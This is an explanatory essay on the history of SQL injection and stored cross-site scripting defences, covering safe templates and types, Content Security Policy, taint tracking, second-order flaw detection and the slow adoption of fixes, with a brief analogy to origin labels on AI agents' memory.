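Template engines can do much of this work. A template is a page with gaps for data, and many engines encode each value as they fill a gap, so programmers don't have to remember to do it. But most engines in 2014 used HTML encoding for every gap, which would leave the guest book's button open to attack. A contextual engine detects whether a gap is in text, an address, a style setting or a script, and applies the right conversion or check for that context.

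Programmers sometimes need to turn this protection off. Kern's photo site lets users write an "about me" text with fonts, colours and links, which encoding would spoil. The template therefore exempts that field, on the assumption that the site's text editor produces only safe markup. But the editor runs in the user's browser, so an attacker can bypass it and send the server any markup, which the site stores and later shows to other users. Kern thought such a flaw could easily arise if the programmers of the page and of the server each misunderstood who was responsible for cleaning the text.

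### Types that record where a string came from

Google forbade such exemptions in templates and used a value's type to mark it as safe. Programming languages assign each value a type, such as number or string, and in many languages the compiler rejects a program that uses the wrong one. Google's programmers added types such as `SafeHtml`, for markup that cannot run an attacker's script, and `SafeUrl`, for addresses that are safe to use in links. A strict template encodes every ordinary string but inserts a `SafeHtml` value as markup.

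Only a small number of reviewed libraries may create these values. On the photo site, the server reads the "about me" text from the database and passes it through a sanitiser, which removes any markup that could run a script and returns a `SafeHtml` value. The text keeps this type until it reaches the template. If a programmer forgets the sanitiser, the template receives a plain string and encodes it, so users see untidy text but no script runs. The type preserves information that would be lost by joining strings, and the compiler can check it.

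The sanitiser's library still needs a function that marks a string as safe without checking it. Google limits which code may call this function and requires a security expert to review each use. Other checks stop programmers from bypassing the templates and passing strings directly to dangerous browser functions. Google described exemptions from its safety checks as very infrequent in a submission to NIST, the US standards institute.

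Google applied the same idea to SQL. Its internal interface for one database accepts queries only as `TrustedSqlString` values. Programmers can build these values from text in the program itself or from trusted configuration files, but not from arbitrary strings. WordPress's double prepare depended on building queries from arbitrary strings, which this rule prevents.

Kern's 2014 article gives bug counts for two large Google applications, each with more than 1,000 templates. One switched to strict templates in early 2013. Google's staff recorded 31 cross-site scripting bugs in it in 2012 and four in the year to mid-2014, all in the first six months of that period. In the other application, which had not finished switching, the count fell from 21 to nine. Kern called these figures anecdotal, because changes in the code and in programmers' training could also have affected them. There was no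 comparison group, but the larger fall occurred in the application that had completed the switch.

The method can still fail if reviewers miss a mistake in the sanitiser or the template engine, and some programming techniques can bypass the types. Kern also mentioned a few rarer kinds of cross-site scripting that encoding does not address.

### Content Security Policy as a second layer

Jim and colleagues proposed limiting the damage when encoding fails. A browser can always detect when it is about to run a script, and a site's programmers know which scripts the site needs. The site could therefore send a policy with each page, and the browser could block any script the policy doesn't allow. Content Security Policy (CSP), which Firefox and Chromium first supported experimentally in 2011, works this way.

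A traditional policy lists the hosts from which a page may load scripts. By default, it also blocks inline scripts, which are written directly in the page. This would stop the guest-book attack even if the programmer forgot to encode the message, because the attacker's script would be inline. But many sites had inline scripts of their own and would have had to rewrite their pages. CSP therefore has a setting, `unsafe-inline`, that allows all inline scripts, including an attacker's.

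*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) measured how well these policies worked in practice. The researchers, all at Google, searched an index of about 106 billion web addresses and found policies on almost 1.7 million hosts. Many hosts used the same ready-made software with the same policy, and removing duplicates left 26,011 distinct policies. The researchers then checked these automatically for four weaknesses that would let an attacker who had found an injection flaw run a script despite the policy.

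| Weakness | Policies meant to restrict scripts (22,425) | Strict policies (2,437) |
|---|---|---|
| Allows any inline script | 87.63% | 0% |
| Leaves plug-ins such as Flash unrestricted | 9.4% | 14.28% |
| Allows scripts from any host | 21.48% | 0% |
| Approves a host with an unsafe page or library | 79.17% | 41.65% |
| At least one of these | 94.68% | 51.05% |

The researchers could still bypass just over half of the strict policies, meaning those without obvious mistakes such as `unsafe-inline`. The main cause was the list of approved hosts. Some hosts supply data as a script that calls a function, and they let the requesting page name the function in the web address. An attacker can put a command there instead, and the browser runs it because the script comes from an approved host. Other hosts carry AngularJS, a library that evaluates expressions it finds in the page, including any that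 an attacker put there.

Of the 15 hosts that policies approved most often, 14 could be used to bypass the policy, including several that belonged to Google. Two of the 14 worked only if the policy also allowed scripts to run text as code. Longer lists of approved hosts were riskier, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies with 12 approved hosts, the median number.

These figures describe policies, not successful attacks, since an attacker would first need an injection flaw in the site. They probably understate the weaknesses, because the automated checks looked only for certain known bypasses. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to study how 10,000 highly ranked domains had used CSP over time. They found that some seemingly secure lists included expired or misspelled domain names that let an attacker bypass the lists.

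Approving a whole host is thus much like trusting everything in a database.

Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended approving individual scripts instead. The server generates a random value, called a nonce, for each page it sends and includes it in the policy and in the tag of every script that belongs on the page. The browser runs only scripts with the matching nonce. This works particularly well against stored attacks, because the attacker saved the script before the server generated the nonce and so could not have known it.

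Scripts often load other scripts, which would not have the nonce. The researchers therefore proposed a setting called `strict-dynamic`, which lets a trusted script pass its permission on to scripts it loads. Google had used a list of approved hosts for Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. The policy needed five major changes during 2015, and the list grew to 15 long addresses, at least one of which still allowed a bypass. After the switch to nonces and `strict-dynamic`, the policy had needed no changes by the time of the paper.

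In this case, nonces made a policy easier to maintain. Based on hundreds of past bugs at Google, the researchers also expected nonces to block a large majority of cross-site scripting, but they gave no measured rate. Nonces fail if the attacker's text lands inside a script that already has one, or if a trusted script loads another script from an address the attacker supplies. Even with all injected scripts blocked, an attacker may be able to add a fake form to the page and collect what users type into it. The researchers therefore treated CSP as a backup for encoding.

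### Trusted Types

Encoding on the server also misses text that scripts add to the page later. Many modern sites build much of each page in the browser, where their scripts assign text to a property called `innerHTML` and the browser interprets it as markup. If a script assigns an album title from the server to `innerHTML` without encoding it, careful encoding in the server's templates doesn't protect the page.

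Google's engineers proposed a web standard called Trusted Types, which brings the idea behind `SafeHtml` into the browser. When a site turns on enforcement, the browser rejects plain strings at `innerHTML` and other places where text could become a script. It accepts only values of special types, which scripts must create with conversion functions the site defines. If a developer forgets a conversion, the browser raises an error instead of running an attacker's script. Compile-time checks cover only the code that a company compiles with its own tools, but the browser can also catch unsafe assignments by outside libraries on the page.

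Google built safe types and Trusted Types enforcement into the frameworks its programmers use for web applications. Kern's 2024 article reports that, ten years earlier, Google typically found tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year in each large application, such as Gmail. By 2024, the total across all applications built on these frameworks was in the low single digits. Nobody had ever reported such a flaw in the web version of Google Photos. Some of the remaining risk came from older code that Google had exempted from the rules.

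These are Google's own counts, and they include only flaws that someone found. Kern does not separate the effect of Trusted Types from that of templates, safe types and other changes over the decade. Still, chance or better training alone would not easily explain a fall from tens of flaws in each large application to a handful across all of them, especially since Google had tried training first. The results support making the right conversion the default at the point of use, with browser checks to catch what programmers miss.

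Google also had unusual control over its programmers' tools. According to its 2024 overview of its security practices, most of its large services share one code repository and a central build system. Its security engineers can ban a dangerous function throughout that repository, use automated tools to replace old calls to it, and require expert review of any exception. Kern says a small team maintains the safe libraries and checks that serve many thousands of web programmers. WordPress had no such control over its plugins when it had to repair `prepare()`.

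## Tracing untrusted data through storage with taint analysis

Safe templates and prepared statements protect only the code that uses them, so the owner of an older application first has to find the queries and pages that don't use them. A scanner can find many first-order flaws by submitting test scripts in every field, in hundreds of encodings if necessary, and checking the server's responses.

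Second-order flaws give no such immediate sign, and in 2004 Ollmann judged that the scanners of the time could not find most of them. *Second-order Code Injection*, in a version on Ollmann's website TechnicalInfo, warns that such tools gave "false comfort" to the organisations relying on them.

Besides using the unique identifiers and listening server described earlier, a better scanner might have to submit the same test string between 100 and 10,000 times, depending on how busy the site is, to get it into a list of popular searches. It would also have to revisit the whole site at intervals to look for changed pages. Ollmann thought these methods could uncover most flaws in popularity lists and in queries that combine several submissions. Some flaws in staff tools and statistics reports would show up only if the listening server ran for hours or weeks.

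Even so, Ollmann expected manual work to be quicker and more thorough if the testers could see the internal systems. They would need diagrams of how data moved between applications and would have to search the storage areas for their test strings throughout the test.

Attackers also had to work blind and wait to learn whether an attack had succeeded, while first-order flaws were plentiful and gave immediate results. For these reasons Ollmann rated the probability of a successful second-order attack as low, but expected it to rise as companies fixed their first-order flaws.

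Taint tracking labels untrusted data at the source and carries the label wherever the data flows. Testers can then see a dangerous use of the data without waiting for a test string to appear.

### Perl's taint mode

The Perl programming language, which many early websites used, has built-in taint tracking. A programmer turns it on by starting the program with the `-T` option. According to Perl's security manual, the language then labels command-line arguments, environment variables, all file input and the results of certain system calls as tainted.

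The label spreads as the program runs. If `$arg` is tainted and the program joins it to the word `bar`, the result is tainted too. If the program then tries to use the result in a shell command or to change a file (the sinks here), Perl stops with an "Insecure dependency" error.

To remove the label, the programmer normally matches the data against a pattern and extracts the part that matched. The manual's example accepts only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, dots and at signs. Perl relies on the programmer to choose the pattern carefully and does not check it, so the pattern `.+`, which accepts almost any text, also removes the label. The manual describes the mechanism as "intended to prevent stupid mistakes, not to remove the need for thought".

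### How a database removes the label

Perl labels everything it reads from a file as tainted, including a guest book kept in a text file. Most sites use a database instead, which Perl programs reach through a library called DBI. According to the *DBI* manual, the `TaintIn` setting checks for tainted data in the arguments to most of the library's functions, including the text of a query, and `TaintOut` labels most of the returned data as tainted. Both are off by default, even in taint mode. O'Reilly's *Taint* documents an older version that had a single setting for both jobs, also off by default.

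Anley's example of a user named `admin'--` shows why both settings matter. Suppose a Perl site in taint mode stores this username safely. When the attacker changes the password, the program binds the new password as a value but inserts the stored username directly into the query text.

| `TaintIn` | `TaintOut` | What happens to the password change |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | The query runs and changes the administrator's password |
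| On | Off | DBI checks the query, finds no label, and runs it |
| Off | On | The username has a label, but DBI does not check for it |
| On | On | DBI finds the label and refuses the query |

A programmer could easily stop at the second row. Lester (2006), in a post on the Perl Foundation's news site, urged programmers to use taint mode in every web program. A reader commenting on the post quoted the claim that with taint mode and `TaintIn`, SQL injection attacks "can't happen". That is true for text that comes straight from a form, if the programmer never removes a label carelessly, but not for text that has been through the database, because `TaintIn` can only detect labels that are still there.

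Taint mode would not have protected the guest book's administrator under any of these settings. Even an accurate label gives protection only at a sink where something checks it. A web program of this kind sends its pages to the browser by printing them, and Perl doesn't check what a program prints. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) points out that Perl omits this check in its guidance for Perl programmers.

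### Joining writes to reads

Taint mode also detects a problem only when the program runs the dangerous line. Static analysis examines the source code without running it, so it can cover paths that no tester has tried. In *Finding Security Vulnerabilities in Java Applications with Static Analysis*, Livshits and Lam (2005) used it to look for unchecked input that could lead to SQL injection or cross-site scripting.

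Storage also makes static analysis harder. An analyser can trace the guest book's message from the form to the command that saves it, but no further. The approval page reads the message from the database, and that line of code doesn't show who supplied the text. An analyser that assumes stored data is safe will miss the attack, while one that assumes all stored data is dangerous will flag every value that the site's own staff entered.

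Kieżun, Guo and colleagues had already dealt with this using a tool that runs the application. It generates sample inputs, tracks tainted data through the program and its database accesses, and alters the inputs to turn a suspicious flow into a working attack. This method can confirm that a flaw is real, but only on paths that the inputs reach.

Dahse and Holz (2014) presented the first automated static analysis for second-order flaws in *Static Detection of Second-Order Vulnerabilities in Web Applications*. The method analyses how an application writes to and reads from persistent stores, such as databases and session data (what a site remembers about a visitor between requests). It then connects the points where data enters a store with the points where it leaves. In the guest book, it would find that the public form writes unconverted text to the message column and that the approval page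 reads the same column into its HTML. It would then connect the two into one path from the visitor to the administrator's browser.

Dahse and Holz found 159 second-order vulnerabilities in six popular web applications, including HotCRP and OpenConf, which academics use to manage conference submissions. They also analysed applications from earlier studies and found several critical vulnerabilities that those studies had missed.

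Six applications are too few to estimate how common such flaws were on the web, and the total excludes any flaws the method missed. But the result supports Ollmann's complaint about testing. Ten years after that paper, well-known software still contained many second-order flaws, and a tool could find them once it connected writes with reads. The tool had to reconstruct that connection from the source code because the stored data carried no record of its origin. This kind of analysis works best when one team can see all the code. If the help desk's tool is a separate product, the analyser may have the code that writes the data but not the code that reads it.

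### Too many labels and too few

For efficiency, Perl labels data conservatively and may treat a whole expression as tainted if any part of it is. In an example that the manual marks "Insecure (although it isn't really)", Perl blocks a harmless command because an unrelated tainted value appears in the same expression.

Perl also misses some real influence. If a program tests a tainted value and sets the result to one of two fixed words, the attacker determines which word is used, but the result has no label because both words came from the programmer. This is right for the sort order in the earlier PHP example, where only the program's own `DESC` or `ASC` enters the query, but wrong if the words are "approve" and "reject". A program could even make a complete, unlabelled copy of a message by testing each character and writing out a matching character of its own. Labelling everything that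 depends on a tainted decision would cover these cases, but the label would soon spread to much of the program.

Taint tracking can also lose labels when no decision is involved. Perl never labels the keys of a hash, its table for looking up one value by another. If the guest book counts messages per visitor in a hash keyed by visitors' names, the names it reads back from the hash are no longer labeled as untrusted.

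Programmers also remove labels themselves. Joe Brenner described the usual routine in a mailing-list message preserved in *dbi untainting philosophy* (2000). A program tries to put form data in a database, Perl raises an error, and the programmer uses a pattern to extract what should be stored. A sensible pattern for names would allow letters, apostrophes and hyphens, so that O'Brien and Bassington-Bassington could register, but the username `admin'--` also fits it. Perl has only one kind of label, so a value that passes a check designed for one use is treated as clean for every use.

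The blog post *Perl, DBI and MySQL wrongly reads zeros from database* (billauer.se, 2019) describes a bug that appeared when Perl labelled data from the database. The workaround was to turn on `TaintIn` alone, which removed the checks on database data that protect against second-order injection. The blogger called this "a small sacrifice", since data from the network would still be labelled, and wondered whether anyone else still used Perl's tainting.

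### Why Ruby dropped taint tracking

The Ruby programming language borrowed taint tracking from Perl and later removed it. Yui Naruse, a Ruby developer, proposed the removal in 2019 in *Remove $SAFE, taint and trust*. Naruse showed with a short test that text from a web address arrived without a taint label when it came through Rack, a standard interface between Ruby programs and web servers. Ruby could still carry labels, but the library that received the input never attached them. Naruse added that the feature took a lot of work to maintain and had itself caused several vulnerabilities.

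Other developers agreed. Benoit Daloze noted that Ruby had to check both strings for a label whenever a program joined them, which slowed even programs that never used the labels. Jeremy Evans observed that code often called the functions for adding and removing labels only to make an object work with some other function. One programmer admitted using the taint label to keep track of which objects had been modified.

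An earlier Ruby proposal, *$SAFE should be removed*, had pointed out that taint tracking could serve as a security mechanism only if all code, including extensions written in C, handled the labels properly. Ruby 2.7 made the labelling functions do nothing, and Ruby 3.2 removed them.

Perl kept taint mode, but since version 5.18 people who compile Perl have been able to leave it out, because its checks slightly slow every program.

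### Sources and sinks in current tools

The method has lasted better in tools that analyse source code. CodeQL, which GitHub offers for finding security flaws, still traces paths from sources to sinks. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) explains that it can follow data within one function or, with more computation, across the program. Taint tracking extends this to steps that change the value, such as joining a visitor's name to other text. The analysis happens before the program runs, so it adds no runtime overhead.

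The treatment of storage is less settled. Tweag (2025), a software consultancy, explains that CodeQL users normally count only remote data, such as web requests, as dangerous, because an attacker who can alter local files can already compromise the program. This reasoning is reasonable for a settings file that only the owner can edit, but not for a database meant to hold messages from strangers.

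Users can change the setting. GitHub's *Code scanning is now more adaptable to your codebase* (2023) announced a trial option that adds local sources to remote ones for Java programs. In November 2024, the contributor egregius313 proposed in *Go* (2024) describing database reads as local sources for Go programs. CodeQL's Ruby collection also has a specific check for stored cross-site scripting. So a current tool can find second-order flaws, but whether it checks for them may depend on the language and on an option that users must select.

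### Recording origin in the store

The simpler of two ways to close the gap is to treat everything that comes out of storage as untrusted, as Perl does with files. How much this disrupts the program depends on what happens at the sink. Google's strict templates encode any ordinary string, whatever its source, and a harmless name still displays correctly. But Perl's taint mode stops the program, so each unnecessary label causes a failure and gives the programmer a reason to turn the labels off.

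The other way is to store the origin with the data. The guest book's table could have a column recording that a message came through the public form from an unknown visitor. Any program that copied the message into a report would also have to copy this record, and text derived from several entries would need the origins of all of them. Origin labels on an AI agent's data likewise need to stay with the data when it is stored, copied or combined. If the agent's memory stores only the text of a note, the label is lost.

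If programs will treat data differently depending on its source, storage must preserve a record of that source. Dahse and Holz's results and the gap in DBI both support this general rule. The record should state the origin, such as "public form", rather than a verdict such as "checked", because a verdict reflects only the use the original programmer had in mind. A programmer who later adds a new use can work out from the origin which check or conversion that use needs.

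## How long the web took to adopt the fixes

Sound remedies for injection existed long before most web programmers used them. Comparing four dates for each flaw helps to show where the time went: when someone publicly described it, when a sound remedy existed, when that remedy became the default, and when the flaw became rare. A remedy is the default when programmers get it without asking for it. (The same dates can measure progress against prompt injection, which got its name in 2022.)

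| | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting |
|---|---|---|
| Public description | December 1998 | February 2000 |
| Sound remedy | 1992 in ODBC, 1997 in JDBC, 2004 in MySQL | 2000, as advice to encode data on output |
| Remedy by default | From 2005 in frameworks such as Django, but never in PHP's own database functions | From 2008 in frameworks such as Django |
| Flaw rare | Perhaps on websites, but not in reports of new flaws | Not yet |

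### A remedy older than the attack

ODBC, Microsoft's standard interface between programs and databases, appeared in 1992 and supported prepared statements. Java's equivalent, JDBC, offered them from February 1997. Programmers valued them mainly for speed, because a database could parse a query once and run it many times.

The remedy for SQL injection was effectively available six years before rain.forest.puppy first described the attack, in an article that already recommended parameters. Programmers who used ODBC or JDBC had the remedy but were slow to use it.

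Many websites, however, ran on PHP and the free database MySQL. MySQL introduced prepared statements only in June 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. For five and a half years after the *Phrack* article, programmers using PHP and MySQL had no prepared statements in the database itself. They could use escaping instead, and PHP did some of it for them.

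### PHP's magic quotes

PHP had a feature called magic quotes, which put a backslash before every apostrophe, double quotation mark, backslash and null byte in the data that arrived with a web request. MySQL treats a backslash followed by an apostrophe as a literal apostrophe, so a visitor's apostrophe could no longer close a string. A beginner could insert form input directly into a query and be safe from the simplest attacks without having heard of them.

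The PHP Manual's *What are Magic Quotes* describes separate settings for different data sources. `magic_quotes_gpc`, which applied to web requests, was on by default, while `magic_quotes_runtime`, which applied to data read from databases and text files, was off.

These defaults left PHP sites open to Anley's attack. Suppose a visitor registers as `admin'#`, where `#` starts a comment in MySQL. PHP changes the name to `admin\'#` for the registration query, and MySQL stores it without the backslash. When the visitor later changes the password, the program reads the name from the database and PHP adds no backslash, so the query changes the password of `admin` instead.

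Programmers probably also learned the wrong habit from the defaults. Form input worked when they joined it to a query, so they had little reason to learn that stored data needs escaping too. PHP's settings reflected the same assumption that the guest book's second programmer made, that the database was part of the trusted site.

Turning on the second setting would have closed this gap but caused other problems. PHP would then have added backslashes to every stored value, including values that the program only displayed. The first setting already had this problem. The PHP Manual's *Why not to use Magic Quotes* gives the example of a form that sends an email with the escaped quotation marks visible in the message. Programs also behaved differently between servers, depending on the setting. The manual's *Magic Quotes* page advised turning the feature off and escaping data "at runtime, as needed".

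### Removing a bad protection

Magic quotes were hard to remove because they stopped some first-order attacks. PHP's developers planned to deprecate the feature in version 5.3.0, where it would still work but produce a warning, and to remove it in version 6.0.0. Version 5.3.0 came out in June 2009, but PHP 6 was never released.

Two years later, most of the people the warning was meant for still did not see it. Convissor (2011), in *Magic Quotes in PHP, the Finalé*, explained that PHP showed the warning only if an administrator had explicitly turned magic quotes on. The configuration files that came with PHP turned them off, but PHP turned them on if no file gave a setting, and administrators who relied on that default saw no warning. Some of their programs depended on magic quotes to escape SQL without anyone knowing. If PHP stopped adding backslashes without a warning, those programs would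 immediately become open to injection.

Convissor proposed spreading the change over several versions. The next version would give a warning, and a later one would give an error that stopped any server without an explicit "off" setting. PHP's developers chose to remove the feature sooner, in version 5.4.0, released in March 2012. Convissor withdrew the proposal.

Other software was built around the old behaviour. The content management system TYPO3 itself added backslashes to all request data, so that its code would receive the same input on every server. TYPO3's *PHP Magic Quote Handling removed* records that it did not stop until version 7.5. That was more than three years after PHP removed the feature.

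PHP's database functions changed just as slowly. The original MySQL functions accepted a query only as one finished string. PHP added replacements that supported prepared statements, but kept the old functions for more than a decade afterward.

| Date | PHP version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | 5.0 | The mysqli functions arrive, with prepared statements |
| November 2005 | 5.1 | PDO becomes part of PHP |
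| June 2009 | 5.3 | Deprecation of magic quotes |
| March 2012 | 5.4 | Removal of magic quotes |
| June 2013 | 5.5 | Deprecation of the original MySQL functions |
| December 2015 | 7.0 | Removal of the original MySQL functions |

Seventeen years passed between the *Phrack* article and the event in the last row. Even then, PHP had removed only the functions that could not use prepared statements. mysqli and PDO still run queries built by joining strings, which Google's `TrustedSqlString` does not allow.

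A removal also takes effect only when a site upgrades. The *Security* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 survey of the web found that about 2% of the headers identifying the software behind a page listed PHP 5.3.3, a version from 2010 that still has magic quotes.

### Twelve years of reports

Most evidence about how common these flaws are comes from CVE, a public catalogue that gives each reported flaw in a product its own number. Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda (2012), in *Have things changed now?*, studied the entries from 1998 to 2009 in the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds a type and a severity to each CVE entry. They started with 39,081 entries and dropped 1,301 that had no disclosure date. They identified injection flaws by using the database's categories and searching the descriptions for "SQL injection" and "cross-site scripting". They checked a sample of 324 SQL injection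 entries by hand and found seven misclassified.

Reports of the flaws rose steeply from 2004 to 2006, and the number in 2009 was about the same as in 2006. The researchers had expected a bell curve, in which reports would rise as people learned of the flaws and fall as programmers adopted the remedies.

Attackers were still succeeding with the simplest possible input, so the reason was probably not that programmers had fixed the easy flaws and attackers had moved on to harder ones. The researchers collected working attack strings for 2,632 flaws and looked for tricks that would get past a filter, such as encoded quotation marks or a comment in the middle of a keyword. Most strings contained none, although tricks had become slightly more common in SQL injection.

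The researchers then compared well-known applications with obscure ones, counting an application as popular if Wikipedia had an article on it or its maker. Over the years, popular applications made up a shrinking share of those with SQL injection flaws but a roughly constant share of those with cross-site scripting flaws. Most of the growth in reports came from new applications that each had a single report. The popularity test is crude, but the pattern is consistent with established projects learning to protect their queries while new ones kept making the same mistake.

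Cross-site scripting flaws also took longer to find than SQL injection flaws. In the ten applications with the most reports, flaws present since the first release were found after an average of 4.33 years for cross-site scripting and two years for SQL injection. Scholte and colleagues thought this was because a program reaches its database from relatively few places, which programmers can find and protect, while almost any part of a page can display a visitor's text.

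### Has SQL injection become rare?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are "now rarely seen in websites". The article gives no figures for either claim. The claims could refer to the number of attacks, the share of websites with the flaw, or the number of newly reported flaws. Only the number of newly reported flaws has a long public record.

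The early part of that record fits the NCSC's account. *Tracking Software Security Topics* (2024), which used keywords to sort CVE entries up to 2016, found that SQL injection reports fell sharply after 2009, while cross-site scripting reports went up and down. But the numbers later rose again. MITRE, the non-profit that runs CVE, based the 2025 edition of its annual list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on 39,080 entries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). Helme's *XSS ranked #1 top threat of 2025 by MITRE and CISA* counts the flaws of each type in MITRE's data.

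The total happens to be close to the number that Scholte and colleagues analysed, which makes the shares easy to compare.

| | 1998 to 2009 | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 12 years | About one year |
| Entries | 37,780 | 39,080 |
| SQL injection | 4,825 (12.8%) | 3,758 (9.6%) |
| Cross-site scripting | 5,413 (14.3%) | 7,303 (18.7%) |

SQL injection makes up a smaller share of reported flaws now than it did in the earlier period, but the number of reports did not peak around 2010. A single year brought more than three-quarters as many reports as that whole period. The two counts used somewhat different classification methods, but that could hardly explain so large a difference.

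MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second. SQL injection was third in MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2024), as it had been in 2023. It moved up because a memory error that had been second fell to fifth, so its rise is weak evidence that programmers are getting worse at protecting queries.

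The ranking also combines the number of reports with their average severity (MITRE, 2026), and SQL injection flaws tend to be severe. *Cleaning the NVD* (2020), a study that corrected errors in the US vulnerability database, found almost twice as many critical SQL injection flaws as critical flaws of the next type.

By contrast, injection has fallen in OWASP's Top 10, a list of risks to web applications. It ranked first in 2010, 2013 and 2017, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. But OWASP groups flaws into broad categories and redraws them between editions. In 2021 it merged cross-site scripting into injection, so the later rankings cover a wider category than the earlier ones.

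None of these lists can be used to test the claim about websites. MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE*, a report on the years 2001 to 2006, notes that CVE covers only distributed software, which leaves out custom code on individual sites, such as a shop's own ordering system. CVE also counts a flaw in a plugin once, however many sites use it. MITRE attributed much of the early rise in reports to small free applications written by inexperienced programmers. Beginners could test these applications by typing an apostrophe into a form, and some of the applications had few or no users.

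The number of reports can therefore rise while the share of vulnerable sites falls, if more people examine more obscure software. Scholte and colleagues saw a shift towards unpopular applications, which makes this plausible. The NCSC's statement may well be right about ordinary websites, but it rests on professional experience, and no survey here confirms it.

### MOVEit and the "unforgivable" flaw

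A single flaw in widely used software can do more harm than thousands of flaws in obscure plugins. In 2023, the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection to steal data from customers of MOVEit, a program for sending large or confidential files between organisations. Its maker, Progress Software, issued patches for three critical flaws between 31 May and 15 June. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) reports the security company Emsisoft's count of 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people affected.

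Many of these people had probably never heard of MOVEit. The organisations that ran it could not have fixed its queries, because only the manufacturer could decide to use prepared statements.

CISA and the FBI published their alert on 25 March 2024 in response to the MOVEit attacks, according to Dark Reading's *CISA Seeks to Curtail 'Unforgivable' SQL Injection Defects* (2024). The word "unforgivable" comes from a 2007 MITRE paper on flaws that are well documented and easy to exploit. The agencies asked senior executives at software companies to order a formal review of their code, and asked customers to find out whether their suppliers had done one.

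They recommended using prepared statements throughout the code, with libraries that make the safe method the default and automatic checks before a change enters the product. They called the alternative, cleaning input, "brittle" and difficult to enforce at scale. Kern had described a similar approach at Google a decade earlier. The alert imposed no penalty on companies that ignored its advice.

SQL injection still appears in products whose makers should know it well. CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, a list of flaws that attackers have used, includes a 2025 SQL injection flaw in Fortinet's FortiWeb, a firewall that is meant to protect web applications from such attacks.

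Still, attackers use only a few of the flaws that researchers report. The 2025 Top 25 lists four SQL injection flaws from CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, compared with 20 for operating system command injection, where input reaches a system's command line. Four is a minimum, because CISA can list a flaw only if someone has detected its use in an attack.

By August 2026, CISA was making the same argument about a larger group of flaws. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that 41.5% of the entries in the catalogue belong to types, including injection and memory errors, that have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA said these flaws persist because of the culture of software companies, not because they are technically difficult to fix.

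### Many policies, little protection

Browsers first supported Content Security Policy, their second layer of defense against injected scripts, in 2011. Adoption has been slow. HTTP Archive found a policy on 21.9% of sites in 2025, up from 18.5% the year before. Even that figure overstates protection against injected scripts, because most of these policies do not try to control scripts. Sites most often use them to make the browser load everything over encrypted connections and to stop other sites from displaying the page inside their own.

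Among the policies that restrict scripts, 92% include `unsafe-inline`, which normally lets an attacker's inline script run. Browsers ignore this setting when the policy also has a nonce, so somewhat fewer than 92% let these scripts run. About 20% use nonces and about 10% use `strict-dynamic`. Google's researchers recommended combining the two in 2016.

A second survey, Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*, found similar adoption. Its crawl of the million most popular sites on 13 June 2026 got responses from 819,002, of which 170,057 (about 21%) had policies, compared with roughly 1,400 in 2016. Only 46.8% of the policies contained `unsafe-inline`, because Report URI counted every policy, not just those that restrict scripts. The company sells a service for monitoring such policies, so it has an interest in showing that they are weak, but HTTP Archive has no such interest and its figures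 are no better.

Few site owners seem to have chosen Trusted Types, the newest of these protections, though the surveys differ widely on how often it appears. Report URI found the setting that enforces it on 318 sites, or 0.04% of those that responded. HTTP Archive found the setting in about 12% of the policies it collected from mobile pages, always in the same line, which sends reports to an address with "Android" in its name. HTTP Archive could not explain why. Thousands of site owners would not write the same line independently, so it probably comes from a single provider whose content appears on many pages.

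### What sped adoption up

The best-supported explanation is a safe default. At Google, cross-site scripting fell after the company built the remedies into its tools, according to Kern's figures. Report URI found that the number of sites that ask browsers to report network errors rose from around 12,000 in 2020 to 289,021 in 2026. About 97% of them send the reports to the same address at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and had turned the feature on for its customers. This feature does not prevent injection, but the shared address shows that one company's decision changed the settings of hundreds of thousands of sites. Similarly, about 96% of the sites made with GoDaddy's website builder have a Content Security Policy, according to HTTP Archive.

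The only evidence that safe defaults reduced SQL injection is the timing. Django, a Python framework for building websites, has passed values separately from its queries since its release in 2005, and other frameworks offered similar tools. Reports of SQL injection fell a few years later. Nobody has compared sites built with such frameworks to similar sites built without them over those years, so better training or a change in what researchers looked for could also have contributed.

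PHP removed its original, unsafe MySQL functions in December 2015, too late to explain the fall in reports, which began in 2009. The removal may have prevented later flaws by forcing programmers to rewrite old code, but some will have replaced each old function with its mysqli equivalent and kept building queries by joining strings.

David C credits "a decade of compromises and data leaks" for better defaults. Breaches do draw attention. The Samy worm came midway through the steep rise in reports that Scholte and colleagues measured, and the MOVEit attacks led to the CISA alert. It is harder to show that this attention reduces the number of flaws. Reports did not fall in the four years after Samy, and SQL injection rose in MITRE's ranking the year after the alert, but neither fact proves that the attention had no effect.

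The effect of rules for companies that accept payment cards is even harder to assess. The card industry's security standard has required them to guard against injection since its first version in December 2004. Most of the code it covers is custom code on merchants' own sites, which CVE excludes, so the public record would not show an improvement. Two newer requirements, 6.4.3 and 11.6.1, oblige merchants to authorise the scripts on their payment pages and to detect changes. Both became mandatory at the end of March 2025. Content Security Policy can help with both, and its use grew that year, but it had already been growing for years.

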